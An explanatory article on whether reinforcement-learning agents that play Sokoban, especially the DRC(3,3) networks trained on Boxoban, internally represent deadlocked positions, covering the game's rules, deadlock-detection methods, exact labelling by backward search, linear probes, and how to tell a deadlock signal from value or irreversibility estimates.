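# Do Sokoban-playing agents represent deadlocked, unsolvable states?

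## Sokoban, deadlock and the agents that have been studied

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player on a small walled grid pushes boxes until every box is on a target square. The player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Walking into a box pushes it one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player can't pull boxes. This makes the game hard, because the player can't undo some pushes, and some of those make the puzzle unsolvable. A deadlock is a position from which no sequence of legal moves puts every box on a target.

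AI researchers have long used Sokoban to test planning, and since 2019 several groups have studied one family of neural networks that plays it well. These networks learn by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with numerical rewards. They are *model-free*, meaning that nobody gives them a simulator of the game or explicitly trains them to build one. They nearly always win on ordinary levels, so they must mostly avoid deadlock, but this doesn't show that anything inside them represents that a position has no solution.

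### One bad push

In the small level below, hash signs are walls, the dollar sign is a box, the full stop is the target and the at-sign is the player.

```
#######
#     #
#  $ .#
#  @  #
#     #
#######
```

Four moves solve the level: left, up, right, right. The first two bring the player to the left side of the box, and the other two push it onto the target. If the player goes up first instead, the box slides against the top wall. To push it back down, the player would have to stand above it, inside the wall. The box can now move only left and right along the top row, which has no target, so that single move has made the level unsolvable. The game continues without any signal that this has happened, and the player can still walk around and push the box sideways until the episode ends.

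This deadlock is easy to see, but others involve several boxes and can be found only by searching. No known general test for deadlock stays fast as boards grow. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which places it among problems with no known fast method.

Well-trained agents do fall into deadlocks. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) describe a level on which their agent pushes one box a square to the right, then permanently blocks a third box from reaching its target while trying to bring a second box to its target. Their plain-language summary for the research organisation FAR.AI, *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), also reports that the agent sometimes locks itself into an unsolvable position.

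An agent that avoids the upward push in the little level above could be doing so for several reasons. The network might contain a signal that tracks solvability itself, present in lost positions and absent in the rest. It might only predict less reward after the push. Or training might have instilled a habit of not pushing boxes against that sort of wall, with no estimate of anything further ahead. All three produce the same behaviour on this level but differ on other levels, because solvability depends only on the position, whereas expected reward also depends on who is playing. A solvable position that is too hard for an agent may have as low an expected reward for that agent as a lost one.

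### The levels and the reward

Most of this work uses the levels and network design from *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019), a DeepMind study of whether a network with no built-in planning machinery could behave like a planner. The team released the levels as a dataset called Boxoban. Each level has four boxes and four targets on a 10×10 grid whose outer ring is always wall, leaving an 8×8 playing area.

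Boxoban has three grades of difficulty, and earlier networks defined two of them by failing:

- The *unfiltered* levels come straight from a random generator, with 900,000 for training and 100,000 for testing.
- For the *medium* set, Guez and colleagues trained a small network that solved about 95% of the unfiltered levels, generated fresh levels, and kept each one that this network could not solve in ten attempts.
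- For the *hard* set they trained a larger network on a mixture of unfiltered and medium levels until it solved about 85%, then took the first 3,332 levels from a separate medium set that it failed ten times over.

"Hard" therefore means hard for a particular kind of network. The label does not measure how many deadlocks a level contains, though levels with many traps were presumably more likely to pass the filter. The unfiltered set also includes some difficult levels, because the random generator sometimes produces them and nothing removes them.

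Taufeeque and colleagues give the agent a reward of −0.1 for every step, +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, and +10 for finishing the level. In evaluation, an episode ends after 120 steps if the agent has not finished. In training, the limit varies randomly between 91 and 120 steps to prevent strong correlations over time between the returns.

This reward scheme has no term for deadlock. In the small level, the upward push that makes the level unsolvable earns −0.1, the same as the correct first step to the left. The episode continues after the level becomes unsolvable, and the agent receives no special penalty. It loses reward only later, through a long run of −0.1s and by missing the bonus of 10. A push that causes deadlock can even earn +1 if it puts a box on a target where it permanently keeps another box from reaching its own.

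Published papers disagree on the size of the step penalty. Guez and colleagues give it as −0.01, while Taufeeque and colleagues use −0.1. The difference matters somewhat for deadlock, because the step penalty is part of the reward an agent loses when it gets stuck. Over 120 steps, the penalty adds up to 12 points at the larger value and 1.2 at the smaller. In both cases, the agent also misses the 10 points for completion.

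### How the network chooses a move

The network is a DRC (Deep Repeating ConvLSTM). A DRC(D,N) has D layers, each run N times per move, and most of the work has been on DRC(3,3). The description below covers the version that Taufeeque and colleagues trained and released.

The input is an image of the board with one coloured pixel per square. An encoder made of two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position, turns this image into a grid of the same size with 32 numbers at each square. Each of the 32 numbers belongs to a different *channel*, so each channel is a 10×10 map of the board.

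The encoded board then goes to three ConvLSTM layers. An LSTM, or long short-term memory, is a recurrent unit: it carries a memory from one step to the next, and learned gates control how much of the old memory stays and how much new content enters. A ConvLSTM lays this memory out as a grid, so that every square of the board has its own. For each square and channel the update is

c_new = f × c_old + i × j

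h = o × tanh(c_new)

Here c is the layer's stored memory, or *cell state*, and h is its output, or *hidden state*. The factor f, between 0 and 1, scales the old memory. The term i is the new content, and the factor j, also between 0 and 1, scales how much of it enters the memory. The factor o scales the output. Each layer computes f, i, j and o with 3×3 filters from three main inputs: the encoded board, the hidden state of the layer below, and its own previous hidden state.

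One pass up through the three layers is called a *tick*. The network makes three ticks per move, using the same weights each time, and the top layer's output at one tick feeds the bottom layer at the next. The agent therefore runs nine layers of computation in sequence before it acts. The network's memory also persists from move to move. A 3×3 filter carries information only one square at a time, which is slow when the relevant wall is on the far side of the board. To spread information faster, the network takes the mean and the maximum of each channel over the whole board and feeds a combination of the two back to every square.

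After the third tick, the network flattens the top layer's hidden state into 10 × 10 × 32 = 3,200 numbers and passes them through 256 hidden units. These units feed two outputs, called heads.

The first is the *policy*, which assigns a probability to each of the four moves. The second is the *critic*, a single number that estimates the reward still to come. Guez and colleagues define its target as the expected value of

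R_t + γR_(t+1) + γ²R_(t+2) + …

where R_t is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.97, the value in both their training and that of Taufeeque and colleagues, a reward 30 steps away counts for about 40% of its face value. The expectation is for the agent as it currently plays, mistakes included.

A critic's value estimate should drop sharply at a deadlock whether or not the agent represents solvability. In the small level, the discounted reward from the start is about 9.7 for a player who takes the four-move solution. After the push against the wall, with 119 steps of −0.1 ahead, it is about −3.2. An accurate critic's estimate would therefore fall by nearly 13 points in a single move, purely because it predicts reward well.

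The critic also affects how the agent learns to avoid deadlocks. During training, each update changes the probability of the chosen move in proportion to g − v, where g is the return estimated from what followed the move and v is the return the critic had predicted. A push that causes a deadlock tends to bring a return well below the prediction, so the update makes that push less likely in similar positions. Many such updates could produce an agent that avoids deadlocks without requiring the network to represent them. Training might still well find a feature that tracks solvability, because it would help both heads. When the trained agent plays, the policy head picks the move without using the critic's prediction, although both heads use the same 256 units.

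### Size, training and success

The DRC(3,3) of Taufeeque and colleagues has 1,285,125 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. About 0.8 million of them are in the final readout, leaving about 0.5 million for the rest of the network, including the recurrent part. Guez and colleagues list just over 2 million for the same architecture. Taufeeque and colleagues asked them about the difference and learned that the two networks are similar in size and that some of the published counts were a typographical error.

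Training used IMPALA, a standard algorithm for learning from many games played in parallel, on the 900,000 unfiltered training levels. It ran for 2.003 billion steps of play, an odd figure caused by a rounding error. The table gives the percentage of levels solved during training, on the unfiltered test set and the medium validation set, alongside results for a ResNet. This ResNet is a convolutional network with no memory between moves and more than twice as many parameters.

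| Steps of training | DRC(3,3), unfiltered | DRC(3,3), medium | ResNet, unfiltered | ResNet, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4 | 47.9 | 87.8 | 18.6 |
| 500 million | 97.9 | 66.6 | 93.1 | 39.7 |
| 1 billion | 99.2 | 70.4 | 95.4 | 50.0 |
| 2 billion | 99.3 | 76.6 | 97.9 | 59.4 |

Guez and colleagues report higher numbers on the harder sets, with best results of 95% on medium and 80% on hard, but these are not directly comparable. Their strongest agents on these sets trained directly on medium levels, and the one that reached 80% on hard was a DRC(9,1), which has nine separate layers instead of three layers run three times.

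The medium set seems more useful for studying deadlock than the unfiltered set, since DRC(3,3) fails on nearly a quarter of medium levels and on less than 1% of unfiltered ones. But a solve rate doesn't show whether the agent made a level unsolvable with a bad push or ran out of time in a position it could still have solved. Telling these apart requires checking whether each final position is solvable.

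### Probes, F1 scores and thinking steps

Researchers commonly train a *linear probe* to find out what a network represents. They run the network on many positions, record its activations, and label each example with the property of interest. Then they fit a linear classifier that predicts the label from the activations alone. The probe has a list of weights w_k for each possible label k. It multiplies each weight by the corresponding activation in g and adds up the products to get a score, l_k = w_k · g, then predicts the label with the highest score.

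Researchers keep the probe weak because if it could compute the property itself, its success would show little about the network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes that take the 32 activations at one square and assign one of five labels, which requires only 160 weights. They also trained baseline probes on the raw board to check how well a probe could do without the network's activations. Even a probe that beats its baseline shows only that the information is present in an easily readable form. Testing whether the network uses that information requires changing the activations and observing what the agent does.

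Researchers often score probes with *F1* in preference to plain accuracy. Take the label "deadlocked". Precision is the share of positions the probe calls deadlocked that really are, and recall is the share of truly deadlocked positions that it catches. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. It is useful here because a probe can have high accuracy while missing rare labels. One of the baseline probes of Bush and colleagues had to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. For most squares the answer is "never". The probe gave that answer nearly everywhere and was right 93% of the times it did so, yet its F1 was exactly zero for up, down and left. Its *macro F1*, the equally weighted average of F1 over the five labels, was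 about 0.25.

Deadlock raises the same problem, because on unfiltered levels a probe that always predicted "solvable" would almost always be right, yet its F1 for deadlock would be zero.

A *thinking step* is a step on which the network processes the same observation again and the agent does not move. Each one gives DRC(3,3) three more ticks of computation. Guez and colleagues introduced thinking steps as a test for planning. They forced up to ten at the start of an episode and found that this helped on medium levels. They reasoned that extra time to think should matter most where a wrong decision has irreversible consequences, as when a move causes deadlock.

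### The three main studies

Three papers have studied the internals of these networks in detail. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) trained and released a DRC(3,3), used probes to read its future moves from its activations, and changed those activations to redirect it. Bush and colleagues (2025) probed their own DRC(3,3) for where the agent will step and where it will push boxes, and found that it forms and revises plans in those terms. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied the network released in the first paper, found that individual channels encode the plan, and traced the weights that build it.

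The first and third of these examine the same trained network, so their findings are not fully independent, although *Path Channels* also reports the main mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starting points. Bush and colleagues studied a network that takes as input an 8×8 symbolic board with seven values per square instead of a coloured image, and that trained for 250 million steps, about an eighth as long. A finding that holds in both networks is better supported than one from either alone. All three papers set out to explain planning, so their evidence on unsolvable positions comes from experiments designed for another purpose.

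## Labelling positions as solvable or deadlocked

Testing whether a network represents deadlock requires correctly labelled positions, and the labels have to come from the rules of the game, not from the agent's results. The walls and targets never move during a level and the boxes are interchangeable, so a position is defined by which squares hold boxes and which square holds the player.

Now draw an arrow from one position to another whenever a single legal move leads from the first to the second. Veger (2011), in *Hashing Methods in Sokoban*, works with a graph of this sort, though with one arrow per push. If G is the set of positions with every box on a target, then a position s is

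- *solvable* if s is in G or some path of arrows leads from s to a position in G;
- *deadlocked* if no such path exists.

A deadlocked position leads only to other deadlocked positions, so the label changes at most once in a game. It can change only on a push, because a player who has walked somewhere can walk back. Many pushes are irreversible but still leave the position solvable.

The position includes the player's square because it can affect whether the puzzle is solvable. In the two corridors below, the box and the target are in the same places.

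```
#######    #######
#@$  .#    # $@ .#
#######    #######
```

On the left, the player pushes the box to the target in three moves. On the right, the player can only push the box away from the target and can never reach the other side of the box, so the position is deadlocked.

Some of the boxes are often enough to prove a deadlock. Culberson (1997), in *Sokoban is PSPACE-complete*, calls a set of boxes an *unrecoverable configuration* if no sequence of moves puts all of them on targets. A position that contains such a set has no solution, wherever the other boxes are. Any solution to the full position would still work with the other boxes removed, since the player would walk where it previously pushed them. Most quick tests for deadlock look for a small set of this kind.

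### Dead squares

The small level below has two boxes and two targets.

```
#######
#  $ .#
# $  .#
# @   #
#######
```

Ten moves solve it: left, up, right, right, right, left, left, up, right, right. Below, (1,3) means the first row and third column inside the walls. The boxes start at (1,3) and (2,2), and the targets are at (1,5) and (2,5).

A dead square is one from which a box can never reach any target, even if it is the only box on the board. Both Veger and Peters (2023), in a bachelor's thesis on a Sokoban solver, find these squares by working backwards. They start with a single box on a target and pull it in every possible direction. A pull needs two free squares in a line next to the box, one for the player to stand on and one to step back into. They repeat this from every square the box reaches, then do the same for the other targets. Any floor square that the box never reaches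 is dead.

From the upper target, the box can come left along the top row as far as (1,2). It can't reach (1,1), because the player would have to step back into the wall. From the lower target it can come left as far as (2,2), for the same reason. No pull brings it into the bottom row, since the player would have to back into the bottom wall. That leaves seven dead squares, marked x:

```
#######
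#x   .#
#x   .#
#xxxxx#
#######
```

Three of the seven squares are corners, where a box can't move at all. On the other four, a box can still slide along a wall but can't reach a target.

A careless version of this procedure leaves some dead squares unmarked. If the program checks only that the two squares beside the box are free of wall, it ignores whether the player can get to them. In this level there is a junction below the target:

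```
######
###.##
#@$  #
### ##
######
```

The player can push the box right into the junction, but then needs to stand below it to push it up, and the box blocks the way there. So the box starts on a dead square. A program that ignores the player's position pulls the box backwards from the target to the junction and then to its starting square, and wrongly labels that square safe. Tracking the player's position during the pulls fixes this.

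### Frozen boxes

Suppose the player in the two-box level begins by going up. The lower box moves to (1,2), next to the other one:

```
#######
# $$ .#
# @  .#
#     #
#######
```

Neither box is on a dead square, yet neither can ever move again. Peters describes a recursive test that finds this. It starts from the box that the player has just pushed and looks at the horizontal and vertical axes separately. The box is blocked along an axis if

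- there is a wall on at least one side of it, since a push needs room for the player on one side and for the box on the other;
- the squares on both sides are dead squares; or
- there is a box on at least one side that is itself blocked along both axes.

A box that is blocked along both axes is frozen. Because of the last condition, the test calls itself on neighbouring boxes, and it marks each box it has visited so that it doesn't loop forever between two neighbours.

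The wall above the box at (1,2) blocks it vertically. The box has no wall to its left or right, and only the left-hand square is dead, so whether it is blocked horizontally depends on the box at (1,3). That box also has a wall above it, and to its left is the box at (1,2), where the test began, which is already marked and counts as an obstacle. The box at (1,3) is therefore blocked along both axes, and so is the box at (1,2).

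A frozen box makes a level unsolvable only if it is off target. According to the documentation of JSoko, a Sokoban program that detects some deadlocks for its users, the level is lost if a frozen box is off target, even if that box isn't the one just pushed. Without this condition, the test would label the completed two-box level as a deadlock, because the boxes at (1,5) and (2,5) are both frozen.

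### Closed areas and impossible assignments

In the next position both boxes can still move, and neither is on a dead square.

```
#######
#.  $ #
#  @# #
#.  $ #
#######
```

The narrow column on the right has two entrances, with a box in each. From the left, the player can only push a box to the right, which puts it in a corner. To push a box left towards a target, the player would have to stand in the narrow column, but the boxes block both entrances. If either box were absent, the player could walk in through the free entrance and push the other one out.

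Sokoban players call an area that the player can't reach a *corral*. JSoko detects some corral deadlocks by checking whether a box can leave the area or all the boxes can go to targets. Its documentation gives an example in which a box can leave the corral, but only by creating another corral that is deadlocked. A program that stopped checking once a box could leave the first corral would wrongly label this position solvable.

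Other deadlocks arise because the boxes compete for targets. This position comes from the two-box level, after the player has pushed the upper box one square right and the lower one up:

```
#######
# $ $.#
# @  .#
#     #
#######
```

Each box, considered alone, could reach the upper target, but a box in the top row can never come down, and that row has only one target. JSoko's documentation calls this a *bipartite deadlock*, after the matching algorithm that detects it. The algorithm lists the targets each box could reach alone, then searches for a way to give every box its own target. With four boxes, there are only 24 ways to assign them to targets, so a program can try them all.

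These categories overlap. The frozen pair at (1,2) and (1,3) also fails the assignment test, because it has two boxes in a row with one target. A researcher who wants to count deadlocks by kind therefore needs to run the tests in a fixed order and count each position under the first test it fails. JSoko's list also includes boxes that freeze on a target and block another box's route, and diagonal formations of boxes that the player can't open.

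### Why quick tests are incomplete

If one of these tests correctly finds a deadlock, the position is unsolvable, but a position may be unsolvable even if none of them finds one. For example, in Veger's exhaustive search of one small three-box level, nine states remain after every position with a box on a dead square is removed. Eight can all reach one another and include the solution, while the ninth has no legal push and cannot be solved. According to JSoko's documentation, programs like it leave most deadlocks undetected.

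Adding more tests helps, but Culberson's result is a strong reason to expect that no fast test catches every deadlock. He shows how to build a Sokoban level that simulates a Turing machine with a tape of limited length. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. One part of the level is a passage that the player can use freely in one direction, but going the other way pushes a box somewhere from which it can't return. Larger devices store symbols and force the player to follow the machine's instructions, because every shortcut leaves some box unrecoverable. The level has a solution exactly when the machine finishes and accepts its input.

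Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. A general test for deadlock would therefore also predict the outcome of any such computation. The theorem concerns boards of unlimited size, so it doesn't rule out exact answers on a 10×10 board.

The designers of Sokoban solvers met the same difficulty in practice. Slides from the University of Alberta describe hand-coding deadlock detection as hard, tedious and error-prone, and report that the team soon switched to brute force. Junghanns and Schaeffer's *Sokoban* (2001) describes the resulting *deadlock tables* in their solver, Rolling Stone. Before solving begins, a program enumerates the possible arrangements of boxes and walls in a 4×5 region and records which ones are deadlocked. During play, the solver checks each push against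 the table and rejects any that would create a recorded deadlock.

Checking for dead squares cut the number of moves the solver had to consider by about 20%, and the tables cut nearly another 20%. But adding the tables raised the number of levels solved from four to five, of the benchmark's 90. A table can't contain a deadlock that depends on walls or boxes outside its region, and as Junghanns and Schaeffer point out, a deadlock can involve every box on the board.

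Their later method, *pattern search*, raised the number of benchmark levels solved from 24 to 48. It puts the box just pushed on an otherwise empty board and looks for a solution. If that solution needs a square that another box occupies in the real position, the program adds that box and searches again. When no solution remains, the boxes on the test board form an unrecoverable set. In one worked example, the program ends up with four boxes, then finds that three are enough to form a deadlock. Pattern search too has limits on how far it searches.

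### Labelling a whole Boxoban level

Boxoban levels are small enough to make these shortcuts unnecessary. Take one with 35 floor squares. There are 52,360 ways to put four interchangeable boxes on them, and the player can stand on any of the remaining 31 squares:

C(35,4) × 31 = 52,360 × 31 = 1,623,160

This is an upper limit on the number of positions to label. At one byte each, the labels take about 1.6 megabytes. Even an 8×8 playing area with no inner walls would have only 635,376 × 60 = 38,122,560 positions. For comparison, Junghanns and Schaeffer put the upper bound for 20×20 Sokoban at 10^98.

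A backward search labels all of them in one run:

1. Start a queue with every position that has all four boxes on targets. Include one for each square where the player could be standing, since the boxes may divide the board into separate areas.
2. Take a position from the queue and undo one move in every possible way. The player steps back onto a free square, and a box directly in front of the player either stays put or comes along.
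3. Mark each new position as solvable and add it to the queue.
4. When the queue is empty, label everything without a mark as deadlocked.

Each position has at most eight predecessors, two for each direction, so the search makes at most about 13 million backward moves for the 35-square level. A laptop can do this quickly. In related work, Veger's program built the graphs of 25 small levels in under 6.5 seconds in total, though the largest had only 1,515 states. In *Towards deadlock free Sokoban*, Cazenave and Jouandeau exhaustively examined all combinations of four boxes on a benchmark level in 40 seconds, but five boxes took 40 minutes. Having few boxes, as Boxoban levels do, therefore makes such searches much faster.

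Dead squares can make the search smaller. If only 20 of the 35 squares are live, at most C(20,4) × 31 = 150,195 positions have no box on a dead square, and the rest can be labelled deadlocked without searching them. A program can also merge positions that differ only in where the player stands within one connected area. Veger does this, but merging loses the number of moves to the solution, which is useful for another label discussed below.

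The two-box level is small enough to label completely by hand. It has 15 floor squares, so there are C(15,2) × 13 = 1,365 positions. Of the 105 box arrangements, 77 are deadlocked because a box is on a dead square, and six more because both boxes are in the top row. The other 22 are solvable from every player square.

| Label and first test that establishes it | Positions |
|---|---|
| Solvable | 286 |
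| Deadlocked: box on a dead square | 1,001 |
| Deadlocked: frozen box off target | 39 |
| Deadlocked: impossible assignment | 39 |

The direction of the search affects which deadlocks it finds. Cazenave and Jouandeau work outwards from known deadlocks instead, marking a position as lost when every push from it leads to a position they have already marked. This rule can't identify lost positions that lead to each other. In the two-box level, with one box at (1,5) and the other at (1,3), the player can push the second box left to (1,2) and then back to (1,3). Every other push from these two positions creates an obvious deadlock, but the rule never marks either position because each can still lead to the other. A backward search from the solved positions reaches neither, so it labels both as deadlocked.

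Their faster version can also miss positions with no legal push, because it considers only positions from which some push leads to a smaller known deadlock. This is an acceptable tradeoff for speeding up a solver, but it is unnecessary with four boxes.

Cazenave and Jouandeau also try solving levels backwards, and find that pulling boxes creates dead ends too. In one case, after 495,112 positions, their search was one move from the starting arrangement but could never reach it. Such dead ends don't affect the labels, because a position reached by pulling boxes from the targets is solvable by definition, even if no game from the level's usual start could arrive there. To test on positions from real play, the researcher can also search forwards from the start and keep only the labelled positions that this search reaches.

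Finished labels are easy to check. If the search records how many moves each solvable position is from the end, each one that is not already solved should have a legal move to a position recorded as one move closer. The positions labelled deadlocked have no path to a solution if none of them is already solved and no legal move leads from any of them to a position labelled solvable. This proof does not rely on the search that produced the labels.

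### Timeouts, time limits and unrepresentative samples

A solver's failure on a position is not enough to label it deadlocked, because the search may have reached its limit before finding a solution. Junghanns and Schaeffer's solver, Rolling Stone, solved 57 of their 90 benchmark levels with a limit of 20 million search nodes, and two more when they raised the limit to 200 million. Shoham and Elidan (2021), in *Solving Sokoban with Forward-backward Reinforcement Learning*, report that another solver completed the full set in 2020, so the 31 levels that Rolling Stone failed to solve were all solvable.

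Even a search that finishes can miss a solution, because many solvers discard moves that look unpromising. Rolling Stone's rules for sending boxes straight to their targets, for example, can discard the only solution. Solvers can also report solutions that don't work under the real rules. Cazenave and Jouandeau simplify the game by treating a box as finished once it enters the area around the targets, and they acknowledge that this makes their solutions to two of the benchmark levels invalid. A position should therefore be labelled "solvable" only if a known sequence of moves solves it under the real rules, and "deadlocked" only if a complete search finds no solution. All other positions should stay unlabelled.

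The agent's own results are worse evidence than a solver's. If the agent completes a level, every position it passed through was solvable, but a failure doesn't show whether any position was solvable. A trained network failed every hard Boxoban level ten times, yet Shoham and Elidan report that their solver easily solves all Boxoban levels. Labelling positions as deadlocked because the agent failed would also make the test circular, since a network that tracked only its own chance of success would appear to recognise deadlock.

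An agent can also lose because of the step limit. The two-box level takes ten moves from the start, so an agent at the start with nine steps left can't finish, although the position is solvable. Running out of time needs a separate label from deadlock because only the former depends on the step count. If the backward search counts every player step, not just pushes, it gives each solvable position's distance from the solution. The position is out of time if that distance exceeds the steps remaining.

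A sample can be misleading even if every label is correct. In the two-box level, 1,001 of the 1,079 deadlocked positions (93%) have a box on a dead square. A detector that only checked for boxes on dead squares would find all of these with no false alarms and score an F1 of 0.96 for deadlock, but it would miss every frozen pair and every impossible assignment on live squares. The proportions in real games will differ, and a well-trained agent presumably makes fewer corner mistakes than a random player, but a single overall score could still hide this weakness. Scoring each kind of deadlock separately would reveal it, especially on deadlocked positions that neither the dead-square test nor the freeze test catches.

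Sampling every step equally can also let a few early blunders supply most of the deadlocked examples. An agent that deadlocks a level on step 10 of a 120-step episode goes on to produce 110 deadlocked positions, many of them nearly identical and all with the same cause. Taking only the first deadlocked position from each game avoids this repetition. The label must also match the timing of the network's input, because the board is still solvable when the agent chooses the push that causes the deadlock, and the first deadlocked observation comes one step later.

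## Telling a deadlock concept from a low value estimate

Even when positions are labeled exactly as solvable or deadlocked, a network's activity may differ between the two groups because of something that tends to accompany deadlock, rather than deadlock itself. Pushes that the player can't undo and positions with little reward ahead are especially easy to confuse with deadlock.

### Three properties that overlap

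A push is irreversible if no sequence of moves leads back to the position before it. Whether a position is unsolvable depends only on the rules, while its expected reward also depends on the player, the reward scheme and the discount factor.

Every push that causes a deadlock is irreversible, because if the player could undo it, the level would still be solvable. But many irreversible pushes don't cause a deadlock, as the two-box level shows.

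```
#######
#  $ .#
# $  .#
# @   #
#######
```

The ten-move solution contains five pushes. The first three move the lower box right to its target. The player could undo either of the first two by walking round the box and pushing it back, but the third puts the box against the right-hand wall, so it can never move left again. The other two pushes move the upper box right to its target. The first of these is irreversible because the player would have to stand in the top right corner to undo it, and the two boxes now block the way there. The last push wins the level and is also irreversible. A detector of irreversible pushes would therefore flag three of the five pushes in a perfect game. Just after the first flagged push, the player is five moves from winning and the position is worth about 9.3 points under the usual rewards.

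A position can also be unsolvable without any irreversible push. The corridor where the player starts on the wrong side of the box is unsolvable before the first move. After the bad push in the first example, the player can slide the box left and right along the top wall indefinitely, undoing each push with the next, but the level stays unsolvable.

A position can also have a low value without being deadlocked. It may be so far from completion that discounting removes most of the final reward, or so difficult that the agent usually fails. The player may have reached it by walking, which is always reversible.

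### A network trained to estimate reversibility

An ordinary Sokoban agent gets no training signal for irreversibility, but researchers have trained other networks with one. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) train a network to put pairs of events from recorded play into chronological order. They reason that if two events always occur in the same order, an irreversible sequence of actions probably separates them.

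Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explains this with a falling glass and a falling ball. The glass is always on the table before it is in pieces on the floor, so the probability of that order is 1. A rubber ball bounces back up, so "high" comes before "low" only about half the time. The quantity that the network estimates is called *precedence*:

precedence(A, B) = P(A comes before B, given that both occur)

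The researchers train the network to predict which of two shuffled events came first, sampling both from within a time window of fixed length. The recorded times serve as labels, so nobody has to label actions as reversible or irreversible. If the network's confidence that A precedes B exceeds a chosen threshold, the method treats the step from A to B as irreversible.

The researchers use this estimate in two ways. *Reversibility-aware control* rejects any action that the network classifies as irreversible and makes the agent choose again. *Reversibility-aware exploration* (RAE) allows the action but subtracts a fixed penalty from its reward. Sokoban calls for RAE because strict control would make it impossible to solve levels that need an irreversible action, such as those where a target lies next to a wall. Ferret estimates that about half of all levels need at least one such action.

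The Sokoban experiment compared two agents trained with IMPALA, the algorithm also used for the DRC, one with the RAE penalty and one without. Training ran for up to 100 million steps on 1,000 levels. The agent with the penalty got stuck in deadlocks less often and scored higher. It solved nearly all the levels, so the penalty did not stop it from making irreversible pushes when it needed to.

Ferret estimates that only about 1% of Sokoban actions are irreversible, which leaves the network few examples to learn from. Some reversible pushes are also hard to recognise. In one example, the player can move a box away from a wall, but restoring the earlier position takes 17 actions. An agent would seldom do this, so in recorded play the position with the box against the wall would nearly always come second. A network trained to predict which position comes first could easily mistake the push for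 an irreversible one. *Learning to Undo* (2025) similarly criticises fixed time windows for favouring short-range judgments and hiding reversals that take many steps. It also objects to using a single threshold for every state and action, since this needs retuning for each environment.

PAINT, the method in *When to Ask for Help* (2022), instead classifies the agent's current state as reversible or irreversible. This is closer in form to a deadlock label, which also applies to a position. But if "irreversible" means that the agent can't return to where it started, the label would apply to every position after the first box is pushed against a wall, even in a winning Sokoban game.

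The RAE result shows that a network can learn a useful estimate of reversibility from play alone, and that discouraging irreversible actions reduces deadlock. However, the estimator is a separate component with its own training task, and an agent trained only on reward might not develop anything similar. If it did, the feature would respond to every push that causes a deadlock, and a researcher could mistake it for a deadlock detector. To rule this out, researchers need to test it on positions that follow harmless irreversible pushes, such as the three in the two-box solution.

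### When a lost position is worth more

Low value is harder to rule out, because a deadlock nearly always costs the agent reward. The reward scheme of Taufeeque and colleagues makes it possible to calculate how much. With a discount factor of 0.97, the reward at step k counts for 0.97^(k−1) of its face value. The step penalties over T steps therefore add up to

−0.1 × (1 + 0.97 + … + 0.97^(T−1)) = −0.1 × (1 − 0.97^T) / 0.03

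Each box placed at step k adds 0.97^(k−1), and finishing the level at step n adds 10 × 0.97^(n−1). The table applies this to three positions.

| Position | Step penalties | Boxes placed | Completion | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Deadlocked, 100 steps left, no box can reach a target | −3.17 | 0 | 0 | −3.17 |
| B. Deadlocked, 100 steps left, three boxes reach targets at steps 5, 10 and 15 | −3.17 | +2.30 | 0 | −0.88 |
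| C. Solvable, three boxes already on targets, the last one arrives at step 60 | −2.80 | +0.17 | +1.66 | −0.97 |

(The totals come from unrounded figures.)

Position B is unsolvable and C is not, yet B has a slightly higher value, so no value threshold can classify both correctly. The player in B collects three rewards almost immediately, while the player in C waits 60 steps for a bonus of 10, which discounting reduces to 1.66. Without discounting, B's value would be −7 and C's would be +5.

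Without discounting and with perfect play, value would completely separate deadlocked positions from solvable ones with enough time left to finish. Completing a solvable position earns at least 11 points, 1 for the last box and 10 for the level. In a four-box deadlock, the player can gain at most 3 because at least one box never reaches a target. With the same number of steps left, the solvable position is therefore worth at least 8 points more.

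With discounting, the overlap occurs only in unusual positions. With one box left to place, a solvable position drops below B only if the box needs 59 steps or more. Taufeeque and colleagues give 30 steps as the median solution length for an entire unfiltered training level, and a player 30 steps from placing the last box can expect about +2.6. Most solvable positions in ordinary play should therefore be worth far more than most deadlocked ones, so a probe that detected only value could still achieve a high F1 for deadlock.

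The agent's mistakes create more overlap. Suppose one box remains, and the agent finds a 20-step solution 29% of the time, for a return of 4.65, but otherwise uses all 100 steps without placing the box, for −3.17. The position is then worth about −0.9 to this agent, close to B. A is worth less than any position that a perfect player can solve within 100 steps, but it has the same value as a solvable position from which the agent always fails without placing a box.

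A position's value also depends on the time left. With only ten steps left, a position in which no box can reach a target is worth −0.88, the same as B with 100 steps left. The board image contains no clock, and the limit varied during training, so the network can't determine exactly how much time remains. Its critic's estimates may therefore be quite different from the values in the table. The value also depends on how the agent behaves. Taufeeque and colleagues mention that once a level is locked, their agent goes round in cycles until time runs out. If it did that in B before placing the three boxes, B would also be worth −3.17.

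### Rewards that make value a deadlock label

The mismatch between value and deadlock comes from this reward scheme, the discount and the player, so a different value function could do better. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) studies *dead-ends*, states from which an agent will reach an undesired ending whatever it does. Fatemi and colleagues point out in their slides for the paper that the environment signals the undesired ending but not the entry to a dead-end, which may happen long before. The same is true of deadlock in Sokoban.

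Another version of the abstract of *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* adds the condition that an agent in a dead-end can't collect any positive reward. Position B fails this condition because the player can still earn 3 points. It is a dead-end only under the broader definition, and only if an unfinished level counts as the undesired ending.

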